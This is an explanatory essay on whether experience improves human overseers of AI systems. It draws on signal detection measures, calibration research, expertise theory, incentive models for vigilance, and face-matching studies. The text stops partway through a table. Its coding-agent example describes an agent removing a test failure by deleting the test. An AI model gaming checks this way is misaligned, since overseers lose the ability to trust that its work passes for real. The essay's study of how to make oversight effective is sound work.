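# Does experience make human overseers of AI better, or only more confident?

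## What overseers do, and how their skill and confidence are measured

An overseer of an AI system is a person who checks what the system produces or does and has the power to accept, correct or stop it. Hospitals need overseers for software that reads scans, software firms for agents that write and run code, and AI labs for models they have not yet released. These organisations usually choose whoever has been in the profession longest. European law requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and years of service are the easiest sign of competence to find in a personnel file.

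Experience could make an overseer better at spotting mistakes. It could also leave that skill unchanged and make the overseer more willing to let things pass, or only more confident in each verdict. A manager could easily confuse these changes, since any of them can produce someone who works quickly and sounds certain. Researchers can tell them apart with a few measures, most of which grew out of work on perception in the 1950s.

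### Noticing, judging, intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They describe it as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk in whatever turns up, decides whether to act, intervenes if needed, and then resumes monitoring.

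Their radiology example is a tool that looks for fresh bleeding in head CT scans, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the miss endangers the patient, and overrides the tool in the report. The same radiologist is often both the tool's user and its overseer. At a higher level, a clinical lead who learns of a pattern of misses can suspend the tool for the affected patients.

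At a border gate, a face-matching system compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph. An officer may notice that a traveller the system accepted does not look much like the photograph, judge whether age or a new beard could explain the difference, and take the traveller aside. A reviewer overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs programs by itself, may notice that the agent got rid of a test failure by deleting the test. The reviewer then has to judge whether the test checked anything important, and can reject the change or halt the agent before it touches the live system.

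Any of these steps can fail while the others work. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list what an overseer needs: access to the relevant facts, power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A border officer who spots the mismatch but has no authority to hold anyone has the facts but lacks the power. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The usual measures of skill cover noticing and judging, so a good score does not prove that flagging a problem stopped it.

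### Tenure, task skill and AI familiarity

The word "experience" covers at least three things. Tenure is the number of years a person has spent in a job or profession. Task skill is a person's measured ability to do the underlying work, such as reading mammograms or writing code, without AI. AI familiarity is how much a person has used or learned about AI systems.

A person can easily have experience in a field without experience overseeing AI, or the reverse. A radiologist with twenty years of experience may be in their first week of using an AI tool. A programmer two years out of university may have spent most of that time reviewing agents' code and still be a mediocre programmer. Oversight seems to draw on both kinds of knowledge. Gaube and colleagues expect domain experts to judge outputs using their knowledge of the field, but add that the work increasingly requires technical understanding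 of how AI models behave and fail.

Different measures of experience can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it helps. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of mammogram readers, used two proxies for experience. When the researchers grouped readers by position and years in the role, the only significant difference was in the share of cancers found. Radiologists with up to ten years in the role found 72%, while trainees found 53%. When the researchers grouped readers by weekly caseload, the only significant difference was in the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared. Readers with 101 to 200 cases a week cleared 59%, while those with 20 or fewer cleared 75%. The margins of error were wide.

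### Catch rate, false alarms and the criterion

Two numbers describe how well an overseer checks. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. Neither means much alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such yes-or-no decisions, combines them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap: some correct outputs look fishy and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer flags whatever exceeds a certain amount, and that threshold is the criterion.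 Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An overseer with a d' of 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and a higher d' means the overseer tells them apart better. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a measure of the criterion called c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A c of 0 means the overseer leans neither way, a positive c means they are reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means they flag outputs readily.

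Plain accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that are right, depends both on how well a person can tell cases apart and on how readily they say "yes". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who take a memory test for faces, half of them seen before and half new. One scores 84%, doing equally well on old and new faces. The other scores 74%, recognising 98% of the old faces but also claiming to know half of the new ones. Both have a d', a measure of how well they tell old faces from new, of about 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person says "yes" more readily.

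The distinction matters because an overseer with a low d' needs training, better information or a different job, while one whose criterion has risen may only need different instructions. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion has changed, while their ability to see faults has not.

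d' has two limits. It assumes that both groups of evidence follow a normal curve with the same spread. If they do not, d' can change when only the criterion has changed. It is also undefined when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, so analysts adjust such scores by half an item, counting 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5. Researchers who collect graded ratings ("probably wrong", "surely wrong") can avoid most of the first problem. They plot the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion and measure discrimination by the area under the curve.

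Measuring an overseer's skill is difficult in practice because someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and in live work nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. Researchers either wait for those errors to become apparent, as when a cancer appears months after a clear mammogram, or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real work and count how many the overseer catches.

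### One reviewer in year one and year five

A hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs in the first year on the job and another 1,000 in the fifth. Each batch contains 50 wrong outputs. Every figure in the table is made up for illustration.

| Invented figures | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 950 | 95 | 35 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
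| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3.7% |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| d' | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 97% |
| Overconfidence | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |

In year one, the reviewer correctly judges 30 wrong outputs and 855 correct ones, or 885 of 1,000. The z values are 0.25 for the catch rate and −1.28 for the false-alarm rate, so d' is 1.53. In year five, the reviewer correctly judges 935 outputs, the corresponding z values are −0.25 and −1.79, and d' is 1.54.

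This reviewer is no better than before at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Only the criterion has changed, so the reviewer is less willing to flag outputs and now misses 30 errors instead of 20. An annual appraisal would still show improvement, because false alarms are down by almost two thirds and accuracy is up five points. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so a reviewer who flagged nothing would be 95% accurate, and avoiding false alarms can raise accuracy far more than catching errors can.

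Whether the new criterion is a mistake depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The reviewer now misses ten more errors but raises sixty fewer false alarms, which is an improvement if a miss does less harm than six false alarms. That may well be true of typing errors in a product catalogue, but it is hard to believe of bleeds in the brain.

Fifty errors is also a small sample. The margin of error on d' is nearly 0.4 in either direction, so a modest real gain in skill could go undetected.

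### Two ways to be wrong about oneself

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of research on how people judge their own thinking, gives the example of someone who believes they got 75% of the items right and did. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy. The invented reviewer claims to be right 90% of the time in year one, when the true rate is 88.5%, and 97% of the time in year five, when it is 93.5%. The reviewer's overconfidence therefore grows from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points even though their accuracy improves.

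These averages hide a large difference between approvals and flags. Suppose the reviewer states 97% confidence in every verdict in year five. Of the 945 outputs the reviewer approves, 915 (96.8%) are correct, so the confidence is almost exactly right for approvals. But only 20 of the 55 flags are right, so the confidence is about 60 points too high for flags. The 30 missed errors are all among the approvals, and the reviewer's stated confidence doesn't distinguish them from the correct outputs.

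To flag their own likely mistakes, overseers need to be surer when they are right than when they are wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity and use a contrived case to show that it can exist without calibration. A person answers 60% of quiz questions correctly, and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Their average confidence is 86%, an overconfidence of 26 points, but their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Someone who gave 60% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but their ratings wouldn't help find the mistakes. The overconfident person may be more useful for oversight, because a hospital could send every verdict rated below 85% to a second reader.

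People who are better at a task also find it easier to know when they are right. Someone who is purely guessing, for example, gets some answers right by luck but can't tell which. A veteran with more task skill would therefore seem to have better self-knowledge even if that self-knowledge hadn't changed. To correct for this, Fleming and Lau recommend meta-d', which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in the same units as d'. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives an efficiency. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence.

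Researchers need overseers to rate their confidence in each verdict, because a single rating of their overall skill cannot show whether someone who rates themselves too highly is reluctant to admit to poor work or doesn't see it. Researchers also need to define overconfidence, since *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) finds three senses in the literature: overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high among others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. People tend to overestimate their own scores on difficult tasks while wrongly believing that they do worse than others, and they tend to make the opposite errors on easy tasks. A survey in which senior staff rank themselves above juniors is therefore poor evidence that they overestimate their own catch rate.

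### Comparing juniors with seniors, or people with their earlier selves

Most evidence on experience is cross-sectional, meaning it compares different people at one time. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely found 85% of the cancers and correctly cleared 66% of the women without cancer. The other seven found 84% and cleared 56%. These group rates give a d' of roughly 1.4 for the routine readers and 1.2 for the others, so the routine readers did discriminate better, unlike the invented reviewer, who had only changed criterion.

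A hospital can use such a result to decide who should read mammograms, but not to conclude that routine reading made these radiologists better. Doctors who are already good at reading mammograms may choose to read more of them.

Comparisons between senior and junior reviewers also depend on who stays in the job, especially where individual skill varies widely. UCSF (2005), the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, reported that physicians found 77% of cancers on average, but individual rates ranged from 29% to 97%. Suppose a firm hires twenty reviewers, ten who catch 50% of errors and ten who catch 70%, and none of them ever improves. If the weaker ten leave within five years, the remaining seniors average 70%, while the next intake, recruited in the same way, averages 60%. Experience appears to add ten percentage points even though it has no effect. Promotion can have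 the opposite effect if the best reviewers move into management, making the seniors who still check outputs look worse than the juniors. Training also changes over time, so a gap between a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old may come from what their schools taught.

The more direct test follows the same people over time and measures them again. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* makes the case for testing therapists this way and notes that they do not necessarily get the feedback they would need to judge their own decisions. It is based on a 2016 study of the same title by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, which tracked 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with an average of 4.73 years of data per therapist. Each therapist is compared with their own earlier results, so differences in talent and schooling between therapists do not affect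 the comparison.

Following the same overseers over time is harder with AI because the system under review changes. If a new version makes fewer and subtler errors, an overseer's catch rate may fall even though their skill has not changed. Some overseers also leave partway through the study, and those who stay may remember the test items. A sound design would give the same overseers new seeded errors of equal difficulty each year, with enough errors to measure d' with some precision, and ask them to rate their confidence in every verdict. It would also test overseers who are about to leave.

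## Theory: when practice should build skill and when it builds only confidence

Long before people oversaw AI systems, psychologists were asking why practice builds skill in some professions and only confidence in others. Their answers suggest how years of approving and rejecting AI outputs should affect an overseer.

### Which professions learn

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, concluded that two groups of researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision-making researchers, who thought poorly of experts, had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognition researchers, who thought well of experts, had mostly tested people whose subject matter changes little, such as physicists.

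In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and chess masters. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The factors he linked to good performance included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that stays the same while the expert examines it.

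Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe most professions have it. Overseers may well have it too. A programmer who writes excellent code may be poor at finding a single flaw in a thousand lines of an agent's code.

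### What practice needs before it teaches

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Yet they agreed that skilled intuition works by recognising something in the situation that matches a pattern in memory. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably predict what happens next, and if the expert can learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

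Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Researchers found that some nurses could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses couldn't say how. Through careful interviews, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader can practise for just as long without learning to predict prices, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise.

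Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if its feedback is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) recounts his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where forecasters soon find out whether it rained, whatever they predicted.

Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is a hospital ward in the early twentieth century, where a physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but didn't wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease he was predicting. He got plenty of feedback, almost all of it favourable, so more practice would have made him more confident while also making him more dangerous to his patients.

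Even accurate feedback may not reduce an expert's confidence. As an army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt sure that he understood each candidate, a feeling he called the illusion of validity. Skilled and unskilled hunches feel the same, so Kahneman and Klein advise judging an expert by how regular the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

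Experts also differ in how they use those chances. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied elite performers, used the term "deliberate practice" for exercises that target a particular weakness, with full concentration and correction after each attempt. A radiologist can do this by working through old scans with known outcomes and concentrating on the kinds of bleed they tend to miss. Routine work isn't deliberate practice, and a radiologist could clear the day's queue for twenty years without learning the correct diagnosis for many of the scans.

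### What Kahneman and Klein still dispute

Kahneman and Klein, whose article is subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", agree that experienced professionals sometimes have compelling intuitions without real skill, but they have different hunches about how often this happens. In a comment on the website Edge, Kahneman called Klein "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition", but wished there were more psychologists like him.

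Their fields also use different standards for expertise. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by the opinion of their peers and treat the best practitioners as the benchmark. Those in Kahneman's prefer to compare professionals with a statistical model that has the same information. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than novices but less accurate than the model. By the peer standard, an overseer who catches 40% of errors is an expert if nobody else in the department catches more than 30%. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, favour a test of performance in which an expert must repeatedly do better than others.

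Klein and Kahneman also had different experts in mind when they discussed overconfidence. Klein was thinking of weather forecasters and engineers, who usually decline to answer questions outside their field, perhaps partly because they suffer directly when they are wrong. Kahneman was thinking of finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and then feel just as sure about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. An overseer whose missed errors take months to appear is more like the experts Kahneman had in mind.

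Kahneman and Klein differ about algorithms mainly in attitude. When an organisation struggles to introduce a formal method, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see a reason to doubt the method. Both think people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and both warn that supervisors become passive once the algorithm is in charge.

### How confidence grows without skill

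By the 1970s, research on clinicians and other judges had shown that people were often inaccurate but still very confident. In their 1978 article *Confidence in judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth asked how people could stay so confident despite experience. Their answer starts from the fact that people make most judgments to choose between actions, and the action they choose determines which outcomes they later see. An employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done.

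Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise the formal model from the earlier article. It combines the quality of a person's judgment, the share of cases that are good to begin with, the share the person accepts, and any effect that acceptance itself has on the outcome. Under a wide range of conditions, people with poor judgment receive mostly positive feedback and become overconfident. They rarely correct this themselves, because they tend to overlook things that did not happen and seldom seek evidence against their beliefs.

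The same arithmetic applies to an overseer. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and an overseer with no skill approves 900 of its next 1,000 outputs at random. Of those 900 approvals, 45 are bad. If one bad approval in five is discovered, the overseer hears of nine failures and sees an apparent success rate of 99%. Of the 100 rejected outputs, 95 were correct, but nobody uses a rejected output, so the overseer never learns that those rejections were mistakes.

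The table compares this overseer with two others, each of whom also approves 900 of 1,000 outputs. All the figures are invented.

| Invented figures | No skill, system 95% right | Skilled, system 95% right | No skill, system 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 95 of 950 | 60 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| d' | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Bad approvals | 45 | 10 | 9 |
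| Bad approvals that come to light | 9 | 2 | about 2 |
| Apparent success rate | 99% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The skilled overseer catches eight times as many errors as the unskilled overseer of the same system, but their apparent success rate is less than one percentage point higher. A better model would raise an unskilled overseer's apparent success rate by just as much. An overseer whose record improves over three years of software updates could easily attribute the software's improvement to their own skill.

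Overseers can also influence the outcomes by which they judge themselves. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The better service brings larger tips, so he concludes that his predictions were right. A doctor might likewise overrule a tool that recommends sending a patient home, keep the patient in hospital and watch them recover. The recovery seems to justify the decision, although the patient might have recovered just as well at home. The waiter could test his theory by giving some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service, at the risk of losing tips. A hospital can run a safer test by having a second doctor review a random sample of both approvals and rejections of the tool's recommendations.

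Confidence may exceed accuracy very early in learning. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Sanchez and Dunning ran six studies, four of which asked people to learn an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Participants did not start out overconfident, but after a few cases they formed elaborate, faulty theories about the task and their confidence rose sharply. Participants corrected some of those theories as they saw more cases, so their confidence levelled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved, but then their confidence rose again. The other two studies found a similar pattern in how adults of different ages rated their financial knowledge.

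Expertise seems to reduce overconfidence in some fields. The Templeton Foundation describes experiments by Yuhan Han and Dunning in which experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were on average less overconfident than non-experts. The comparison is cross-sectional, so the experts may already have been less overconfident before they became experts.

### How AI oversight compares with these conditions

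AI errors can be too rare to learn from. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day, 240 days a year, will see about twelve errors a year and may recognise only some of them. Kahneman and Klein consider the approval of personal loans a poor setting for human judgment because so few loans default. Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

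Feedback often comes late or never. A customer may not report a wrong answer, and a patient with a missed tumour may go to another hospital. If a failure surfaces months later, the overseer may not remember the case well enough to work out which sign they overlooked.

Many AI mistakes are plausible, which leaves an overseer with weaker cues to learn. Spelling errors and gaps in the argument help an editor spot a careless human writer, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy widened as they read more of a case study. An AI system that gives a long, coherent explanation with each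 answer might therefore make its overseer more confident without making them more accurate.

Developers also replace models every few months. An overseer may have learned that one version invents legal citations but gets dates right, and the next version may do the opposite. Skill at the task itself lasts longer; a bleed in the brain, for example, looks the same whichever tool is running. Frequent replacement therefore mainly makes overseers' knowledge of a particular system outdated, and it may return them to the stage when beginners form confident but faulty theories.

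Automation can also take away the practice that maintains task skill. In *Ironies of Automation*, on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the operator of an automated plant still has to take over when something goes wrong, which requires manual skill to control the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills fade without use, so an operator who only watches may come to handle the plant like a novice. Bainbridge also argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among endoscopists who work with AI. Tenure may conceal such a loss, since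 a programmer with fifteen years in the job may have written little code for the last three.

### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Overseers may have the skill to catch errors and still not make the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School model this as a problem of pay. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a person checking a very reliable system works hard to review outputs that are nearly always right, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the system improves. An organisation may then reasonably delay using AI, let it run unchecked and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

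Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI errs with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. Suppose q(e) = e, effort costs the worker e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct output. The worker's expected gain is

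R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

which is highest when e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5/p. That is 10 units of money when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort itself costs the worker only 0.125 units in each case. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate pay rules do not escape the problem: if pay depends only on accuracy, its cost grows without limit as errors become rarer.

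Their solution is to plant errors in some tasks and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If the employer plants errors in 2% of tasks and pays a bonus of 25, a worker with the same costs chooses an effort of 0.5 however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 units per task.

The workers in this model care only about money and effort, and they know how often the AI fails. Real overseers may also care about patients, take pride in their work or fear a lawsuit, and any of these could keep them checking. They also have to learn the error rate, and learning it is another way experience can do harm. A new overseer may check everything because they do not yet trust the system. After a year they know, correctly, that it is nearly always right, so they have a reason to check less, and their catch rate could fall without any loss of skill.

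### Where the feedback is good

Some kinds of oversight meet the conditions for learning much better than others. Walton (2024), in *Kind and Wicked*, calls computer science a kind environment because programming languages have clear rules and compilers report errors immediately. A reviewer can run an agent's code and see within seconds whether it works. Sales forecasts also suit learning, because the real figures arrive whether or not the overseer approved the forecast.

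People can get good feedback on some errors but not on the ones that matter. A coding agent can run the tests and fix the failures before a person sees the code, so the errors left for the reviewer are mostly ones the tests missed, such as security holes that go unnoticed for a year and designs that later prove hard to change. Programming may therefore become a less kind environment for the reviewer, even if it stays kind for the agent.

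Biopsies also give radiologists incomplete feedback. They give a firm answer about suspicious tissue, so they reveal false alarms quickly, but they reveal few missed cancers because doctors do not usually biopsy patients whose scans look clear. De Véricourt and Gurkan study a related problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, where a person supervises a machine that makes repeated decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), their model shows that selective checking and a lack of experimentation can leave the supervisor persistently unsure whether the machine is better. Hospitals can provide some of the missing feedback by telling radiologists which of the patients they cleared were later diagnosed with cancer.

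Rare errors are a smaller obstacle if they follow a pattern. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. An overseer who knows that a transcription tool fails on drug names can concentrate on those. Organisations can also create feedback by planting errors and revealing the answers straight after each verdict.

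### Predictions that evidence can test

If this account is right, overseers who rarely learn the outcomes of their verdicts should become more confident with years on the job, but their d' should change little. Overseers who learn the outcome of every case, approved or rejected, should improve, and the number of cases they have judged should predict their d' better than their years on the job. Overseers who hear only about bad approvals should improve less than those who also hear about needless rejections.

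An hour of practice on seeded errors with immediate answers should raise d' more than an hour of ordinary review. When a new model arrives, overseers should lose any advantage they had from knowing the old model's tendencies but keep their task skill. Their confidence should exceed their accuracy most soon after they start using an unfamiliar system.

The share of errors that overseers catch should fall as they learn how reliable a system is, unless their employer rewards them for finding errors planted on purpose. Overseers who still do part of the work without AI should be better at taking over from it than those who have stopped.

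The strongest evidence against this account would be a group of experienced overseers who never hear about their mistakes but still get better every year at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

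## Skill tests of passport officers, airport screeners and forensic examiners

Several research groups have given working professionals tests with known answers. In most of these tests, people compare two images, such as a face and a passport photograph or two fingerprints, and decide whether both come from the same person. Passport officers and fingerprint examiners do this every day, often with possible matches that a computer has picked out, so their work resembles that of someone overseeing AI. Many of them rarely find out whether they were right, which should make it hard to improve.

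### Passport officers and notaries

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who had been in the job for an average of eight years and seven months. In one test, students walked up to the officers' desks with numbered cards. When an officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph matched the student at the desk.

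The 30 officers who took this test wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones, which gives a d' of about 2.6. The task was easier than real passport work because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small, varied group of students. A real impostor can look for the passport of someone who resembles them.

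In a harder test, 27 passport officers and 38 students compared new photographs with older ones. Overall, participants correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of those that showed different people, and the officers were not significantly better than the students. The officers took much longer over each pair, but this gave them a small advantage in only one of the four conditions. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs, the officers averaged 79.2%. The general population norm is 81.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

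Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests (the correlations were −0.24, roughly zero and −0.11). With about thirty officers in each test, only a correlation stronger than about 0.37 would have been statistically significant, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Almost all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, but they did no better than untrained students.

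The officers differed much more from each other than from the students. Some got every answer right, while many scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. Officers who did well on the Glasgow test also tended to catch more impostors in the test at their desks, with a correlation of 0.43. A passport office could learn more about an officer's catch rate from the short Glasgow test than from their years of service.

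A much larger study makes it less likely that the smaller studies missed a benefit of experience because of their sample sizes. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, gave an online test to 848 American notaries, who check people's identity before witnessing their signatures on legal documents. She also tested 67 bank employees and 35 students. Average d' was 1.70 for the notaries, 1.77 for the bank employees and 1.87 for the students. The results for d' were about twelve times more likely if years of experience had no effect than if they had one.

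Older people were slightly less accurate in this study, so ageing might have cancelled out the benefits of experience. Papesh tested this by comparing professionals aged 30 to 50 who checked identity documents often, seldom or never. Those who checked them often were no more accurate than the others.

White and colleagues suggest that officers do not improve because they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. When an officer gives an impostor a passport, nothing at the time reveals the mistake. Papesh describes a rare case in which a mistake was discovered. In 2008 a notary accepted an impostor as Clifford Lambert, a Palm Springs art dealer whom the impostor's associates had murdered, and the gang took about $200,000 from Lambert's accounts. The notary had recorded the impostor's fingerprint, which eventually helped to convict six people.

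### Checking a computer's shortlist

Passport officers were also among the first people tested on checking the output of face recognition software. When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares their photograph with a large database and returns the most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant, who may already hold a passport under another name.

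White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built a test from real passport photographs. Each list contained eight faces that the software had selected from more than a million, and in half the lists the researchers replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant. The 24 officers, called facial reviewers, used this software every day. They each judged 180 lists, at 18 seconds per list, and got 48.1% right, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people.

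Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service again did not predict them.

In separate tests on police photographs, the same software put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. White and colleagues concluded that human error could halve the accuracy of the combined system of software and officer in the conditions they tested. The software also made the officers' job harder, because a search of a million faces finds much closer lookalikes than an experimenter can find among a few dozen students. Other AI systems may also leave their overseers with the hardest cases.

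Skill at matching faces seems to help people who work with face recognition software. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, untrained volunteers matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Those who were accurate without the system also tended to do well with it.

### What sets facial examiners apart

The 2015 study also included seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected fraud at the same passport office. They got 69.1% of the lists right, about 21 percentage points more than the reviewers. They had worked at the office for 4.3 years on average, compared with 8.2 for the reviewers, although two had more than 15 years of experience elsewhere.

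Seven people is a small group, but other researchers have found the same advantage. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviews 29 published comparisons of professionals with novices. Twelve of these showed no significant difference, but specialist groups such as facial examiners consistently did better than novices.

Part of the explanation may be the examiners' method. In the 2015 study, examiners overlooked the applicant's face about as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to choose the wrong person. They seem to be especially good at finding differences between lookalikes. UNSW's *Study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015) describes tests suggesting that 27 examiners relied more on fine details than on the whole face. Turning the faces upside down also reduced examiners' accuracy less than untrained people's, according to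 the UNSW Forensic Psychology Lab's *Face Identification by Forensic Experts*.

This method takes time. One test shows people the same pairs of faces for two seconds and then for thirty. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that examiners outperformed students only when they had enough time to study the images. An officer with a queue may therefore gain little from learning the method.

Selection could also explain the advantage. The passport office had no formal selection test for examiners, but people who thought they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, point out that neither talent nor motivation would explain why examiners look at faces differently. Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability, already outperform others after two seconds.

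*Jack of all trades, master of one* compares 85 forensic examiners who specialise in faces, fingerprints or firearms. Each group outperformed the other examiners in its own field, so a general talent for comparing images cannot fully explain their skill. But in fields other than their own, examiners still did better than novices, so they may share some general ability, or perhaps a habit of working carefully.

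Examiners also have senior colleagues who mentor them, discuss their comparisons and tell them when they are wrong, while reviewers mostly rely on short courses. Towler and colleagues found that even a three-day course in the examiners' method did not teach trainees to see faces as examiners do. They think mentoring and feedback may explain the difference, but a study would have to follow new examiners for years to separate their effects from those of selection.

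### Why people miss rare fakes

In most face-matching tests, about half the pairs are mismatches. White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1 in 400 real passport applications is fraudulent. The low-prevalence effect should make such rare fakes harder to catch.

Signal detection theory gives one reason for the effect. If a screener wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, and p is the share of documents that are fake, the best criterion is

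c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

As fakes become rarer, c rises, which means the screener should demand more evidence before flagging a document. The table applies this formula to an invented screener with a d' of 2.

| Share of documents that are fake | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
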